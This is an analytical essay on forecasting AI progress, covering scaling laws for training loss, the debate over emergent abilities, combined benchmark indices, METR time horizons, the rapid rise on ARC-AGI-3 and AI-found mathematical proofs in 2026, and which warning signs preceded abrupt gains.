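Developers first train such a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The software shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate", and takes its negative natural logarithm. It does this for every token and averages the results.

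In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

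Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of the computing power C used in training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Developers could therefore train small models and use the results to predict the loss of a much larger one. Chess ratings followed the same pattern, rising steadily as inputs grew exponentially. But the predicted loss isn't enough to determine which tasks the larger model will be able to do.

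### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. They listed dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores rose sharply.

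Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of these jumps. In one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers scored GPT-3's sums by how many digits were wrong, accuracy improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

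For example, if a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the whole task, a model that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from 12 to 82 per cent. The table shows a hypothetical model whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
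|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | under 0.01% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 36% | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% | 27 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% | 55 |

The second and fourth columns change at a steady rate throughout, but a forecaster who sees only the third column has almost nothing to extrapolate from until year 2.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a better measure can reveal progress hidden by a harsh one. This helps a forecaster only if somebody records the better measure in advance and knows what level the task requires. The jump is still real for users, who need the whole sum to be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

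### One test or many

A single test is useful for only a short time. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023, but by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached only 90.2. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, which leaves hardly any room for scores above 93 per cent. Judged by MMLU alone, progress would seem to have been rapid until 2023 and then slowed sharply.

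Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, provided other models link the tests they took. Ho and colleagues did not use dates in the fit, but the best models' capability still rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67).

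Under the formula, that straight line produces a sudden rise in scores on any one test. If α = 5, a model scores 6 per cent when it is 0.55 units below the test's difficulty and 94 per cent when it is 0.55 units above. At the average rate, the best models would cross that range in two years.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154, in the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which runs to December 2025. At the fitted rate, the best model would have scored the same three months after GPT-5, though the margin of error was several points either way.

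The same analysis found a change of slope, with the index rising about 90 per cent faster after April 2024. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, so that the models learn from their successful attempts at problems as AlphaGo did from games it won. The fitted date is only approximate, since it falls five months before OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview. By the end of 2025, the faster rate had put the index about a year and a half ahead of the old trend. For the five older tasks, a break meant getting about three years ahead of the old trend within five years. The index would reach that lead in mid-2027 if the new rate continued.

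Even a combined index can reflect one company's progress. In a 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 change was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. The slope for Anthropic's models doubled similarly only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once by adopting the same method, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply the two changes together.

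### METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure much like the last column of the table of 20-step tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time the professionals took.

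The first analysis, in March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision found that they had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists time horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 2 hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon therefore doubled about 14 times in the seven years from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about once every six months.

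Epoch AI dates the change of slope in METR's series to October 2024 and estimates the change at 40 per cent. Ho and colleagues' index is consistent with the recent rate. In their fit, a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. This evidence is only partly independent because they used METR's data to link the two scales.

Forecasters who knew this trend well still underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, describes forecasts made when the record time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the researcher guessed 24 to allow for recent acceleration. A month later, these forecasts felt "much too conservative" to the researcher. The record rose from 5 to 12 hours in less than three months, which would have taken about nine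 months at the old rate. Even at the old rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 32 by December.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons had recently been growing tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

METR can't easily settle either forecast. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The horizons are also based on tidy tasks that software can mark automatically, and METR finds that models do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

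### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1 to 70 per cent in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
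| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software compresses the record of a long game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the effect of these changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the new settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list got past the first.

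GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent without a harness, the software around the model. The Next Web's headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), is therefore fair only for the last 37 points. Models other than OpenAI's also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of a separate contest for programs that run offline scored 72.56 per cent.

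The rise was steep even for a single test. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, going from 1 to 70 per cent requires α(C − D) to increase by 5.4. At 0.55 units a year, C rises by 0.37 in eight months, so α would have to be about 15, three times its value in the earlier example. Either the games are all about equally hard for a model, or models improved much faster at this kind of task than in general.

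Every score was below 1 per cent in March, so a forecaster had no trend to extend, but could look at results on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. The winning score on that test was 24 per cent in the 2025 contest and rose to 91 per cent in 2026. OpenAI's researchers write that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July puzzled them, because the same model had finished a Pokémon game and solved a famous problem in mathematics. They had expected higher scores based on these related tasks, and their reasoning proved correct within two months.

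### The mathematics of 2026

That problem was the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that if a network stays connected when any single line is removed, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. Harder results followed in the autumn. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions. His November post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* covers proofs of VP ≠ VNP by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. That problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared in November.

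Famous open problems are an all-or-nothing measure of progress, because a partial proof doesn't count as a solution. If a program can check proofs, the success rate rises more abruptly as a model improves, because the model can try many times and keep an attempt that works. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and the model makes 100 independent attempts. Cutting its error rate from 5 per cent of steps to 2 per cent raises its chance of producing at least one correct proof from 0.4 per cent to 83 per cent. Real attempts share the same weaknesses, so the actual rise is less abrupt, but a modest gain in reliability could still let models solve many open problems at about the same time.

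The clearest advance sign was the olympiad gold medals of July 2025, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had both thought unlikely. A forecaster who accepted this as a win on a smaller task would have expected research mathematics to follow at some point, but the size of the remaining gap was much less clear. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest tests, including the most difficult part of the FrontierMath mathematics set, were still well beyond the best models. They warned that this probably overstated the difficulty, because models had hardly scored on those tests. Scores on the flat part of the curve give little information about when a rise will come.

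### Training loss and computing power as predictors

According to the summary of Pachocki's post, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Loss did not fall smoothly for OpenAI's models, so it was not a smooth quantity behind all these sudden results. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the new rate held until November, OpenAI was more than four and a half years ahead of its old trend by then.

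The models became much more capable during most of the slow period. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with data from the company. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss | Index |
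|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, since loss measures only the first stage of training. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3 despite having a lower loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the mismatch continued in 2026 but in the opposite direction, with improvement in loss accelerating more than improvement in measures of capability.

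Part of the 2026 acceleration may come from how it was measured. OpenAI calculated the losses on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact, though he mostly doubts it. A model trained on more code would also predict this sample better without being better at everything else.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that led the field, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which was less than outsiders had generally assumed. He attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reader, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

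Algorithmic progress is a serious problem for forecasts that use training compute alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who uses 10²⁶ operations each year gets the same result in the second year as 6 × 10²⁶ operations would have produced in the first. A forecaster who put only the number of operations into a scaling law would predict no progress.

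Computing power still matters, because researchers use it to find the better algorithms. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

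(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If so, quadrupling the computing power for experiments speeds up progress by 87 per cent with the same labour. The exponents are assumptions. The two causes also can't be fully separated, because some algorithms help only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* An input-adjusted trend for these models should at least count a company's whole computing budget, including experiments.

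### How the warning signs did

The table applies the five signs to these cases.

| Measure and date | Leading method still gaining? | Rival had won elsewhere? | Easily outspent? | Tested often? | Near a limit? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, early 2024 | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | 90% faster |
| METR's horizon, mid-2024 | Yes | ? | No | No | No | 40% faster |
| OpenAI's loss, end of 2025 | Hardly | ? | No | In private | No | Seven times faster |
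| Research mathematics, end of 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | At the floor | Many famous proofs within a year |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | At the floor | Under 1% to 70% in eight months |

Wins on related tasks again came before the abrupt results. But a general-purpose model has nearly always won at something related, so this warning sign is now almost always present. The same models lead many translation tests, yet people still came first in the 2026 translation contest. The sign was more useful when each task had its own programs and wins by new methods were rare.

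The only warning sign of the break in OpenAI's loss was that a method had stalled, as with Go in 2006. Outsiders couldn't use this sign because OpenAI didn't publish the figures until nine months after the break. All of these changes came from companies that were already among the biggest spenders, not from newcomers with large budgets, so having many competitors in the field did not prevent them.

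Christiano had predicted that usefulness would grow fairly smoothly in such a field. The two combined measures fit his view reasonably well, since their growth rates less than doubled while training methods changed greatly. Single tasks fit Yudkowsky's view better, and so does the loss if the sample of code is representative.

The two most abrupt results both started at the bottom of a measure that gives little or no credit for partial success, a feature that the five older tasks hardly tested. A forecaster could have noticed this beforehand and expected any rise to be steep, but could not have used it to predict when the rise would come. These two cases are also well known because scores did rise. A fair count would include every hard test on which models scored near zero at the end of 2025, including those on which scores stayed there.
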